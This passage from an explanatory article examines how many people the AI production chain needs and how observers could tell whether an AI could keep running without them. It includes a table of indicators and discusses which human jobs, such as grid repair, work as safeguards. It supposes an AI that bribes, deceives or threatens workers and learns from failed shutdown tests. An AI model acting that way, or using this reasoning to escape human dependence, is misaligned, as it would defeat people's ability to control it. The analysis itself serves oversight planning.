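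In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave the end of 2028 as the median date for full automation of AI research, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), whereas the scenario had reached roughly that point in late 2027. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for a slower transition, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government intervention.

### What outsiders could observe

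Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that produces AI, record what people and machines do at each step, and track how many people the chain could lose without stopping. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced workers could be enough to keep an AI running.

No organisation publishes such a count, but several rough signs are already available:

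| Sign | Recent figure | Evidence of growing independence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot output | About 16,000 humanoids in 2025 | Millions a year that last for years | Most new robots may only replace broken ones |
| Staff per factory | 20 humanoids a year per worker, planned at Agility's factory | Hundreds per worker, with suppliers' staff included | The work may have moved to contractors |
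| Power and land | Power at the largest AI data centre doubles every ten months | Large sites that robots build and repair | Factories full of people also use power and land |
| Imported parts | Automated factories buy nearly all their chips and motors | Production continues for years after purchases stop | A large stockpile looks the same at first |
| Calls for human help | Up to 72 hours of unattended metal cutting | Months without a repair crew | People may be helping remotely |

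Lee would watch humanoid robots most closely. If companies mainly buy specialised machines, he expects people to keep the last 1–5% of each job, such as unloading a driverless lorry. Rapid growth in humanoids would suggest that machines were taking over those tasks too. He also says that even robots with poor hands could do most work if they were cheap and reliable, because engineers could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. Cotra would count any automation, specialised or general.

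Imported parts are probably the best evidence of how independent a system is, because they show what it cannot make. Power and land use mainly indicate its size, but they are hard to hide. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. Inspectors could compare the electricity, parts and staff an industrial zone uses with its output.

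A practical test would be to remove all the workers and measure how long production continued. Factories already do this routinely for short periods when they run unattended shifts. Longer tests could be risky because each failure would show the AI what it still had to learn. AI Impacts similarly describes asking an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself as obviously dangerous. Counting the repairs that people already make would provide much of the same information without giving the AI extra practice.

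The human jobs that would protect people most are those that every other industry depends on, that no stockpile can replace for long, and that machines cannot quickly learn. Operating and repairing the power grid meets the first two conditions, since a failure would disrupt other industries almost at once. Maintaining chip-making equipment is harder for machines to learn than most jobs, but an AI with plenty of spare chips might keep running for years without it. Repairing robots could become equally important, because a large robot workforce that could not repair itself would soon shrink.

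Needing people for a step in production is a safeguard only if the AI lacks the machines or the skill to take over that step. A person who just presses a button doesn't provide this protection, because a robot could press it instead. It also helps if the people with the skill work in several countries and for different employers, so that no one could bribe, deceive or threaten them all at once. Lee sees scattered jobs as an obstacle to automation, which also makes them a useful safeguard.

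Companies will be tempted to automate these jobs anyway, since the last few workers may be expensive or hard to find. People might also become unnecessary without anyone noticing. As Cotra observes, nobody would hand a whole sector over to AI that could barely run it, so AI could become able to run a sector without people years before anyone tried it.
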